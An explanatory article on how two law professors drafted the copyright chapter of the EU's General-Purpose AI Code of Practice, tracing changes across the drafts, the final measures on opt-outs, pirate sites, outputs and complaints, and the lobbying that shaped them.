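# Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, drafters of the copyright chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice

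## Who are the two scholars, and what were they asked to write?

Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, and Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, drafted the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) between September 2024 and July 2025. The Code is a voluntary tool that helps developers of large AI models comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

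The Code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright address every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning any company or body that develops a model able to perform many different tasks, such as a large language model, and places it on the EU market. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

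The AI Act covers copyright because developers make such models from text and pictures that automated crawlers gather by the million or billion, and copyright protects much of that material. Rightsholders (the authors, publishers, record labels, picture agencies and others who hold copyright or a related right) want a say in whether and on what terms developers use their work. The copyright chapter sets out what providers should do in one commitment and five measures.

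### The law they had to work with

Each of the EU's 27 member states has its own copyright law, and EU directives bring these laws partly into line with one another. The most relevant directive here dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission, and collecting works for AI training involves copying them. Article 4 of the directive removes the need for permission when the copying is for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information.

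This text and data mining exception applies only if the miner has lawful access to the work, and the miner may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Most importantly, the rightsholder must not have expressly reserved the use, which is known as opting out. For material on the open web, the opt-out has to take an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one. A common example is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages that crawlers may not visit. Commercial miners who meet the other conditions can mine a publisher's work for free unless the publisher opts out, in which case they need a licence.

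Nearly all of this was in dispute when the drafting began. The German copyright scholar Haimo Schack argued that Article 4 does not cover commercial AI training. Peukert (2024), in *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion on a Global Scale*, listed other open questions. Can a rightsholder opt out after the copying has happened? Does an opt-out apply to the work, or only to one copy of it? (A photograph may sit on hundreds of websites the photographer does not control.) Which machine-readable forms count as "appropriate"?

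The AI Act added two duties on top of this unsettled exception. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, including through "state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on, following a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Both duties also apply to providers of free and open-source models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's timetable set enforcement to begin on 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones.

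Phrases like "sufficiently detailed" give an engineer little guidance, and the Act leaves the detail to other instruments, including codes of practice. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed such codes. They entered the Act during the closed final negotiations, apparently through a paper in which France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead of untested rules.

A provider that signs the Code (a signatory) can point to its adherence to demonstrate compliance. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) contrasts this with a harmonised European standard, which would give a provider a presumption that it conforms to the law. Adherence to a code gives no such presumption and is not conclusive evidence, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken Article 53. Signing does bring some trust from the Commission, which has said it will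 concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act. It has to explain its own measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information.

The Code needed official backing to have even this much effect. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, published their finding that the Code was adequate. The Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafting had failed, and that possibility gave providers a reason to take part.

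The Code cannot change copyright law. Peukert (2026), in *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, describes the rules as three layers: copyright law forbids unauthorised use unless an exception applies, Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the Code spells out what that policy contains. So if a photographer validly opted out and a provider copied their picture in the EU anyway, the photographer can sue under national copyright law whether or not the provider signed the Code. A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code does not infringe copyright merely by doing so.

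### Peukert before the Code

Peukert studied law and took his doctorate at Freiburg, then practised at a Berlin copyright and media law firm. In 2002 he became a senior research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for intellectual property in Munich, where he headed the United States department. He moved to Frankfurt as a junior professor in 2008. The following year he turned down chairs in Bonn, Siegen and Linz, and Frankfurt gave him a full professorship, according to *Professorship of the Cluster of Excellence*, a page from Normative Orders, the research centre he joined there. He has written five monographs and more than 100 articles, according to his official Goethe University Frankfurt profile, *Prof. Dr. Alexander Peukert*. His earlier books include work on the public domain (material that nobody owns) and on what kind of thing intellectual property is.

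Peukert is a founding member of the European Copyright Society, a group of academics that no stakeholder funds or instructs, and chaired it in 2023 and 2024. He also sat on the executive committee of ALAI, an international authors' rights association, until 2021. From 2023 to 2025 he was lead legal expert on a copyright study for the Commission, which overlapped for some months with his work for it on the code. In January 2025, while Peukert was helping to draft the code, the European Copyright Society (2025) issued an opinion that found that the directive and the AI Act together leave legal uncertainties over generative AI.

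The article that most plausibly recommended Peukert was his *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), subtitled "A Primer" and published that spring. It covers the history of the two copyright duties, whom they bind, what they require and who enforces them. Its central claim is that the legislature merged two different types of law.

Peukert (2024), in *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence*, explains how copyright differs from the AI Act. Copyright is a private right. Each holder decides case by case who may use what, and every infringement triggers remedies. The AI Act is public regulation, which imposes general preventive duties and leaves enforcement to authorities. A provider breaches it only if its procedures as a whole do not work, and the principle of proportionality rules out zero tolerance.

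He worried that only large associations and collecting societies were likely to get a place in the new governance networks, which rightsholders need if they want the authorities' attention. The individual author, he wrote, is "invisible in this abstract order". Three months later, he was running part of such a network.

He had also taken a side on whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training. The Primer argues, against Schack, that it does. Providers badly needed that reading to be correct, and many rightsholders rejected it. So the AI Office appointed a drafter with a published position on the most commercially important question in the field, though it would have been hard to find an expert without one.

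Other scholars soon took up his treatment of training done outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place decides whether it is lawful. A company that trains its model on servers in Japan is subject to Japanese copyright law, which is permissive about data analysis, and without a further rule it could then sell the model in Europe. The AI Act addresses this in Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Under it, any provider that places a model on the EU market should respect opt-outs "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying happened, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower standards abroad.

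Peukert called the broad reading of this recital *maximalist*. The Act covers providers wherever they are established, much as EU competition law already covers foreign firms. As a result, a model whose training did not respect EU opt-outs may not enter the EU market.

The *minimalist* reading starts from Article 53(1)(c), which refers to reservations "expressed pursuant to" the 2019 directive. The directive does not apply in Japan, so a robots.txt file on a Japanese website is not a reservation under it, and a provider that trains in Japan on Japanese sites has no reservations to identify or respect. EU copyright law also protects only against uses inside the EU, so a policy of complying with it cannot logically require more.

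As an intermediate solution, Peukert suggested a test based on where the scraped website is hosted. If the server is in the EU, the opt-out would bind the provider even when the training happens elsewhere. He acknowledged that the test is weak because a server's location is more or less accidental.

The server test drew little support. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a post on private enforcement in Germany, objects that nothing in the legal text supports the test and that the minimalist reading contradicts the recital's wording. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024), João Pedro Quintais argues instead that recital 106 cannot stretch Article 53 beyond its own terms, because the EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that recitals cannot create duties. He also argues that the server test adds nothing, because scraping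 with a clear link to EU territory already falls under EU copyright law.

Quintais seems to have the stronger argument on legal form. But his reading gives recital 106 very little effect, and it would let a provider avoid the opt-out rules by doing all its copying abroad, which the legislature said it wanted to prevent. In 2024 Peukert thought that the Act "arguably" extends EU copyright law to foreign training, and that providers with global ambitions would have to plan for the strictest rules they might meet. Whoever drafted the copyright chapter would have to choose between the readings or find wording that avoided the choice.

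### Castets-Renard before the Code

Castets-Renard also began in copyright. Her doctoral thesis, *Notions à contenu variable et droit d'auteur*, written under Pierre Sirinelli, is about copyright and concepts of variable content, which are terms the law leaves open so that their meaning varies with the case. The provisions she later had to work with contain many such terms, including "appropriate", "sufficiently detailed" and "state-of-the-art".

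She taught in Toulouse from 2002 to 2019, as a lecturer for the first ten years and then as a professor, and set up a master's degree in digital law there. Her 2009 textbook was one of the first French books on internet law, according to the University of Ottawa's *Céline Castets-Renard*. In 2015 the Institut Universitaire de France, which frees selected academics for research, appointed her for five years. She used the appointment to study digital regulation, with stays at Fordham and Yale.

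By the time Castets-Renard moved to Ottawa in 2019, her field had widened beyond copyright to privacy, online platforms, cybersecurity, autonomous cars and the effects of technology on human rights and equity. The University of Ottawa's *A new era of AI governance* mentions that she had sat in the expert group of the European Commission's observatory on online platforms. In 2024 she received a senior-tier Canada Research Chair in the international and comparative law of AI. The university describes the chair's agenda as identifying the social risks of AI, developing and testing legal rules, and advising policymakers. She also holds a chair at Toulouse's AI institute. Both she and Peukert had worked on copyright before turning to AI regulation, which became her specialty, while his remained copyright.

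### Appointment and mandate

The AI Office accepted applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024. It wanted academics or other independent experts, and its stated criteria were expertise, independence and the ability to do the job. The European Commission's announcement of 30 September, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, also lists geographical diversity and gender balance. A week earlier, three members of the European Parliament had asked how the Commission was choosing the chairs. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reported that the Commission had not answered them when it published the names.

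The thirteen worked unpaid. According to Peukert, most of them came from computer science or AI governance, and he and Castets-Renard were the only lawyers. Both belonged to Working Group 1, which handled both transparency and copyright. Peukert was Co-Chair for copyright and Castets-Renard was Vice-Chair, while two AI researchers, Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, held the same posts for transparency. Peukert later saw little basis in the Act for combining the two subjects, because the duties have different aims and treat open-source models differently. Transparency and copyright ended up in separate chapters.

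The drafters' remit also formally included the public summary of training content, but the AI Office wrote the template for it in-house and let the participants comment once on its preliminary ideas. That left the copyright drafters with only Article 53(1)(c). The loss mattered because every provider must complete the template, while signing the Code is voluntary.

In its call, the AI Office had described the chairs' main task as synthesising submissions and moderating discussion. Peukert says the chairs also wrote the text, that no rule required them to seek consensus, and that they adopted provisions that some or even most stakeholders rejected. He knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument drafted by outside experts in this way, and he finds it odd that the AI Act barely mentions them. The Commission, however, had to clear each draft before publication.

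All the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. The drafts and the Commission's notices are public, but much of what is publicly known about the inside of the process comes from Peukert's academic writing and lectures, and from coverage by his own university, which is not a neutral source. Peukert has reasons to present the experts as independent and their work as a success, but he is also candid about unflattering aspects of the process, including the haste, the unclear responsibility and the Commission's influence.

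He also kept a public list of his meetings, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, with 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025. It gives dates, subjects and, for nearly every entry, the other party, but not what anyone said. Even less is public about Castets-Renard's work. Her research chair's notice of the appointment, the University of Ottawa's *Professor Céline Castets-Renard appointed vice-chair*, links to a presentation on the second draft from January 2025. An outsider can hardly tell which parts of the chapter are hers.

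## How did the copyright rules change from the first draft to the final text?

Drafting took a little over nine months instead of the roughly seven the AI Office had planned. The office's public consultation in the summer of 2024 received 427 submissions. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September and gives April 2025 as the expected date for the final version.

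The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 submissions, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports. The second draft came out on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

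Sources give different reasons for the delay. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) quotes an AI Office official who attributed it to requests for longer consultations. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission was aligning the Code with its guidelines and seeking support from major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. The law firm Slaughter and May blames the copyright rules in part, because neither AI developers nor the creative industries were comfortable with them. These explanations could all be true, since people who dislike a draft tend to ask for more time.

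### Fewer rules, then firmer ones

The copyright rules shrank with each version. The first draft had twelve sub-measures. The second had eleven measures and sixteen "key performance indicators", most of which were documents that a signatory would have to produce. The third had six measures and no separate indicators, and the final text has five measures. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the third version's copyright section as "simplified and clearer", which is fair, but the simplification also removed some duties.

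In all three drafts, signatories would have promised only "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" on several of the hardest points, so a company that tried properly and failed would still have kept its promise. In the final text, several of these promises became plain commitments, but by then the drafters had narrowed what some of them applied to.

### The policy and what outsiders can see of it

All four versions have signatories write a copyright policy, carry it out and put someone in charge of it, but they differ in what signatories have to disclose. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have had signatories keep records of their data sources and of their permissions to use protected content, and give them to the AI Office on request. The copyright rules in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024)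 dropped those records and would instead have required signatories to publish a summary of their policy. The third draft and the final text only encourage signatories to publish the summary.

Under the first two drafts, signatories would have published the names of their crawlers and explained how those crawlers deal with robots.txt. The third draft asked only for "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain this information, with publication as one example. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, complains in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the final version kept this approach and left "all public disclosure commitments" behind. That seems mistaken about crawlers, because under Measure 1.3(4) of the final text signatories commit to making the information public and offering automatic notice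 of updates. Slaughter and May also read the measure as a duty to publish.

### Datasets from third parties

The rules changed most for providers that buy a dataset or download one compiled by somebody else, instead of crawling the web themselves.

The first draft called on signatories to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for a dataset, and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. The second draft went much further. For a private dataset, signatories would have made reasonable efforts to get assurances about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the copyright exceptions, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. Without such assurances, which are usually unavailable for a dataset that anyone can download, they would have examined its description and a random sample of its contents.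 The drafters ruled out any duty to check each work individually.

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard reduced the checks to one. Signatories would have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawler obeyed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the supplier's website. The final text dropped that check too. According to COMMUNIA, Peukert had said at the last plenary session that the drafters were thinking of dropping the checks because every category of stakeholder had criticised them.

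After the deletion, a signatory still has to make sure that any crawler it hires a firm to run respects opt-outs, but it has no specific commitment to check anything when it downloads a finished dataset. This is true even if the crawler used to build the dataset ignored every robots.txt file. The signatory must still have a policy for complying with copyright law, and under the final text that law still applies to material scraped by third parties, but the chapter doesn't explain how the policy should cover such material.

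### Pirate sites and paywalls

The first draft called for "reasonable measures" to keep crawlers away from pirated sources, such as those on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) criticised the use of this list because it reproduces what stakeholders have reported, and the Commission takes no position on whether the listed sites have broken the law.

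The drafters dropped the Watch List and tried defining piracy sites instead. The second draft covered "widely known" websites that offer infringing content on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate uses. The third added that a court or public authority in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) must have recognised the site as a piracy site. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' group, objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that AI services could then scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised. Many could go unrecognised because court proceedings are slow and there are a great many pirate sites.

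The final text keeps official recognition as the test but removes the words "reasonable efforts", so a signatory must exclude the recognised sites. It also replaces the condition about legitimate uses with a requirement that the infringement be persistent and repeated. An EU website is to carry links to the official lists. The final rule is firmer and much easier to check than the first draft's, but it covers fewer sites.

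The rules on paywalls also became more specific. The first two drafts referred generally to ensuring lawful access to protected content, while the third introduced a ban on circumventing technical barriers. The final text names subscription models alongside paywalls.

### Which opt-outs count besides robots.txt

Every version has signatories use crawlers that follow robots.txt. In its comments on the first draft, COMMUNIA set out the well-known limits of robots.txt. A website can use it to turn away particular crawlers but not to refuse AI training as a type of use. Only whoever controls the site can edit the file, so a songwriter whose music is on someone else's platform can't opt out this way. Other signals, such as metadata embedded in an image file, can fill some of these gaps.

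The first draft would already have committed signatories to making "best efforts" to respect other machine-readable opt-outs "in accordance with widely used industry standards". Bristows, a London law firm, noted in *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it was unclear which standards these were, or whether any existed. The second draft made the efforts proportionate to the signatory's size. The third limited them to protocols that met certain tests of adoption and agreement.

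According to COMMUNIA, Peukert defended the softer wording by arguing that robots.txt was the only international standard available, so the Code could demand full compliance only with that. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders replied that signatories could commit in advance to any later standards. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* separately pointed out that the duty to respect an opt-out under the 2019 directive is absolute. A provider training in the EU could make its best efforts, miss a valid opt-out and still infringe copyright.

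The final text removes "best efforts" and requires signatories to identify and comply with other qualifying protocols. A protocol qualifies if an international or European standards body has adopted it. It also qualifies if it is state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rightsholders, and if rightsholders and AI providers have generally agreed on it in talks organised at EU level. The commitment is now strict, but it had little to apply to until protocols were agreed on, and the search for them began only after the text was published.

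The drafters softened two related rules. The first draft would have required signatories, except small and medium-sized firms, to join talks on new standards when the Commission invited them. It would also have required signatories with a search engine to make sure that blocking a crawler through robots.txt didn't make a site harder to find. From the second draft on, the code only encouraged these steps.

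The drafts also dealt with training outside the EU, the question on which Peukert had proposed his server test. The first two drafts repeated Recital 106's wording on copying done abroad, but the third draft and the final text leave it out. The final text refers only to models placed on the EU market, and warns signatories to check national law before they copy anything in a member state. This leaves open the choice between the maximalist and minimalist readings. But the robots.txt commitment has no territorial limit, so on its face a signatory's crawler must obey the file wherever it runs.

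### Infringing outputs

Models sometimes reproduce passages or pictures from their training data. The first draft had signatories take "reasonable downstream copyright measures" against this and encouraged them to get business customers to promise to take steps against repeated output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. AI providers and civil society groups opposed the rule, arguing that Article 53 covers models and not the products built on them. COMMUNIA added that similar output need not infringe copyright, because it may be a parody, a quotation or a private copy.

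The second draft changed the duty to cover the model itself. Signatories would have made best efforts to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training data so closely that it performs poorly on new data. The third draft replaced overfitting with memorisation. Signatories would have made reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model memorises so much that it "repeatedly" produces infringing output. Peukert had doubts about this version too, because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition.

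In the final text, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent infringing reproduction of training content, and they choose the safeguards. The text does not specify a technical cause of such reproduction. It also drops the word "repeatedly", so the duty is no longer limited to outputs that recur.

### Complaints

The first draft only encouraged signatories to name a contact point and accept complaints. The second draft made both into commitments, though small firms did not have to accept complaints. A rightsholder could have complained that a signatory had used a specific work for training without permission.

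The third draft limited rightsholders to complaints that a signatory had broken its commitments under the Code, and it let the signatory refuse to act on complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive. The final text keeps the narrower scope but adds a duty for signatories to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. A photographer who finds her picture in a training set therefore has to link it to a broken commitment, such as by showing that a crawler ignored robots.txt, or else rely on copyright law.

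### The five final measures

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, Peukert and Castets-Renard use "commit" or "will" for what signatories must do and "encouraged" for what is optional. The crawling rules in Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply when signatories crawl the web, or have someone crawl it for them, for text and data mining and model training.

| Measure | Signatories commit to | Only encouraged |
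|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Copyright policy | Draw up, update and implement a policy for complying with EU copyright law, covering every general-purpose AI model they place on the EU market; describe it in a single document that includes the chapter's measures; assign responsibility for it internally | Publish a summary of the policy and keep it current |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Not circumvent effective technical protections, including paywalls and subscription barriers; exclude websites that EU or EEA courts or public authorities recognise, at the time of crawling, as persistent and repeated infringers on a commercial scale | Nothing |
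| 1.3 Opt-outs | Use crawlers that follow robots.txt; identify and comply with other machine-readable protocols that meet the tests of adoption and agreement; publish information about crawlers and opt-out measures, with automatic notice of updates | Support work on new standards and discuss them in good faith with rightsholders; for those with a search engine, take steps so that respecting an opt-out doesn't directly harm the indexing of the content |
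| 1.4 Outputs | Implement appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content; prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alert users to the prohibition in the documentation | Nothing |
| 1.5 Complaints | Name an electronic contact point; accept complaints from rightsholders and their representatives about breaches of the chapter; act on them diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one from the same rightsholder that they have already answered | Nothing |

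The final text omits the specific exemptions for small firms that appeared in the first two drafts. Instead, a recital says that commitments to take "proportionate" measures should match the provider's size.

### A news publisher's case

Suppose an AI company that has signed the copyright chapter is training a new model, and a European news publisher with articles on the open web blocks the company's crawler by name in its robots.txt file. Measure 1.3 requires the crawler to read the file and stay away. The publisher needs to know the crawler's name to block it this way, which is why the duty to publish crawler names matters. If the crawler ignores the file, the publisher can complain under Measure 1.5. It can also sue under national copyright law if the company copied the articles in the EU.

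The publisher also states in its terms of use, in ordinary language, that nobody may use its articles for AI training. Measure 1.3 doesn't commit the company to act on that sentence, because the sentence isn't one of the qualifying protocols. But the measure leaves rightsholders free to opt out "in any appropriate manner", so the sentence may still be a valid opt-out under copyright law.

Courts in Hamburg have taken different views of opt-outs written in ordinary language. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures for its dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The picture came from a stock agency's website whose terms prohibited automated downloading. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the lower court suggested that such terms could be machine-readable, since large language models can process unstructured text.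 In December 2025 the appeal court held that the opt-out did not meet the required form, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

That ruling may not settle the publisher's case. According to the law firm Freshfields, the appeal court considered the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and found that Kneschke had not shown that machines could interpret such a sentence then. A publisher whose articles were crawled in 2025 might do better. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* listed Kneschke's case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice in May 2026.

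Next, the publisher finds its articles in a dataset that the AI company downloaded from a third party. Under the second draft, the company would have had to seek assurances or examine a sample, and under the third, it would have had to ask about robots.txt. The final text requires no such check, so the publisher can't claim that the company broke a commitment unless the dataset's maker was crawling on the company's behalf. Otherwise, the publisher has to rely on copyright law and argue that its opt-out still applied when the company copied the dataset. If that copying happened outside the EU, EU copyright law may not help.

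The articles also appear on a pirate site. If an EU or EEA court or authority has recognised the site as a persistent commercial infringer, Measure 1.2 obliges the company to keep its crawler away. If none has, the chapter doesn't stop the company from crawling it, and the publisher's robots.txt file has no effect there. The text and data mining exception requires lawful access, and the publisher can still argue that the company had no such access to the pirated copies. The publisher could also ask a court to rule against the site, which might bring the site under Measure 1.2 for future crawls.

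Finally, a chatbot built on the model reproduces one of the articles almost word for word. Measure 1.4 applies even if a different company runs the chatbot. A single reproduction doesn't prove a breach, because the company committed to appropriate safeguards, not a perfect result, but it gives the publisher grounds for a complaint. The company has to deal with the complaint within a "reasonable time", which the chapter doesn't define. Measure 1.5 doesn't entitle the publisher to compensation or to have the article removed from the training data, so the publisher would have to go to court for remedies like these.

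## What did rightsholders, AI companies and the Commission press for, and what did each get?

Every participant in the drafting could send written comments on each draft, but AI providers had much better access to the drafters. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Everyone else met the chairs mainly at four online plenaries, where few people got to speak.

### Access to the drafters

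According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, participants in the larger meetings submitted questions beforehand and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react with emojis. Culture Action Europe reported that pre-selected rightsholders and tech companies briefly presented their positions at the first meeting of the transparency and copyright group, on 21 November 2024.

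About 350 organisations had no access to the provider workshops, and US companies made up nearly half of those invited. Sources told the campaigners that the other participants never received the minutes they had been promised. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where a participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers’ Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but they did not get more time with the chairs.

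Peukert defends the workshops by citing Article 56(3) of the AI Act, which says the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and others may only "support the process". He adds that only providers can sign the Code, that the duties bind only them, and that they know best what their technology can do. Other stakeholders could ask the chairs for bilateral meetings.

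The argument justifies holding the workshops but not keeping the minutes from everyone else. It also fits copyright less well than safety testing, since the copyright duties exist largely to help rightsholders enforce their rights. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society groups accused the AI Office of favouring US companies, while others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical.

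The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. A public management professor they consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

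### Peukert's meeting diary

The AI Office encouraged bilateral meetings. Peukert published a list of his meetings because he saw a risk of undue influence and of damage to his reputation, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*. The list's 34 entries break down as follows.

| Other party | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney |
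| Industry associations | 2 | AI Chamber.EU, Bitkom |
| Rightsholders | 5 | The German press agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, the music publishers' confederation ICMP, the academic publishers' association STM |
| Governments | 4 | Germany (twice), Finland, Italy |
| Academics | 4 | European Copyright Society members (twice), researchers on memorisation, a computer scientist |
| Think tanks and campaign groups | 2 | Lisbon Council, Open Future Foundation |
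| Conferences and lectures | 6 | Munich, Berlin, Athens, Paris, Hamburg, Glasgow |
| No organisation named | 2 | |

AI companies had nearly twice as many meetings as rightsholders. The gap was widest between the second and third drafts, when Peukert met six AI companies and two rightsholders. The third draft relaxed several rules. After that draft, he had three meetings with each side.

The list of meetings isn't enough to show that they led to the softer third draft. Companies had more reason to ask for a meeting because the second draft placed heavy demands on them. The list doesn't record who asked for each meeting, how long anyone talked or what they said. One meeting with ICMP, which represents 80 national associations, isn't obviously less important than one with Midjourney. The list also leaves out the provider workshops and any separate meetings Castets-Renard held. She doesn't appear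 to have published a list of her own.

On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that a few leading US companies had seen the latest version of the text when others had not. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission. Peukert's list doesn't settle this either. It has three meetings about the "final version", all with governments in the last week of June, but companies could have received the text from someone else.

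### What rightsholders asked for

On 28 March 2025 a coalition of rightsholder organisations rejected the third draft. STM's *Joint statement on the third draft* concludes that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". SNEP's French version, *Déclaration conjointe des titulaires de droit sur le 3eme projet de code*, lists 37 signatories, from news agencies to voice actors. Helen Smith of the independent music companies' association IMPALA (2025) called the draft "frankly inadmissible".

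The coalition's most basic demand was that AI providers "seek prior authorisation" and abstain from unauthorised uses. The final text doesn't require this, and probably couldn't have, since a voluntary code can't override the text and data mining exception. The demand was based on the coalition's doubt that the exception covered AI training, but Peukert had already argued in print that it did.

The coalition objected that robots.txt was the only opt-out method providers had to recognise. Peukert argued that no other international standard existed, but Culture Action Europe replied that the Code was supposed to "provide best practices that can be used until standards are developed". Rightsholders, who had wanted to choose the method themselves, got part of what they wanted. Signatories must now comply with other qualifying protocols, but a protocol that no standards body has adopted also needs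 general agreement in talks that include AI providers.

Rightsholders also got firmer wording. The coalition had complained that "reasonable efforts" could not ensure compliance with the law. The final text drops that phrase from the rule on pirate sites, and "best efforts" from the rule on opt-outs. The coalition had also called the complaints procedure "an empty gesture" because the draft didn't specify what providers should do about complaints. Signatories must now act on them diligently, though the chapter still prescribes no remedy.

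The coalition had called for proper checks on whether datasets compiled by third parties infringe copyright, but the drafters removed even the weak check that the third draft had included. It also wanted the Code to say that the AI Act's duties apply wherever a provider trains its model, but the final text doesn't settle that question.

None of the 37 organisations was satisfied, and on 30 July they and three others signed IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). It called the outcome "a missed opportunity" and said the Commission had largely ignored the people the rules were meant to protect. The charge that the rules were for the "sole benefit" of AI providers is too strong, given the changes on opt-outs and complaints. But the coalition had good reason to be angry about the datasets, since a rule on crawlers does little for an author whose book reaches the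 developer in a ready-made dataset.

The French government was more positive. In April the Coalition française pour la diversité culturelle's *Code européen des bonnes pratiques sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) had urged it to intervene. According to the French Ministry of Culture, the culture minister, Rachida Dati, said after the duties took effect in August that France had secured a statement that the Code doesn't replace copyright law and a ban on any training on pirate sites. The second claim goes too far, because the chapter's provision on pirate sites covers only crawling, and only of officially recognised ones. Peukert says that member states had little influence on the Code because they weren't ready to contribute so quickly.

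### What AI companies objected to

BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter because it affected how companies collect data, according to a document obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. A source at a non-profit told the group that industry resistance to external testing of models was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

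Companies mainly objected to the due diligence on datasets and the rule on lawful access. Google and Microsoft argued in lobby papers that these measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". Normally a rightsholder who sues has to show that the defendant copied the work, and the companies feared that they would instead have to prove that their data was clean. On copyright, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper on the second draft in the German parliament's lobby register, called for opt-outs and due diligence to be limited to "reasonable efforts" and for no effects outside the EU.

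The third draft included much of the softer wording the industry had asked for. The final text reversed some of this softening on opt-outs but dropped the due diligence checks altogether. Their removal was probably the industry's biggest gain in the copyright chapter, although other stakeholders had criticised the checks too. Companies did no better than rightsholders on the issue of training outside the EU. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, raised that issue with Peukert as late as 4 June.

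Trade associations kept objecting as the text changed. In Euronews (2025), the tech lobby group CCIA said the third draft's copyright and transparency duties "would threaten trade secrets". DOT Europe, representing internet companies, thought the draft had "been somewhat improved" but still went beyond the Act in places. When the final text came out, CCIA Europe said in *AI Act* (2025) that "the copyright section has worsened", with new measures on complaints, search engines and opt-outs.

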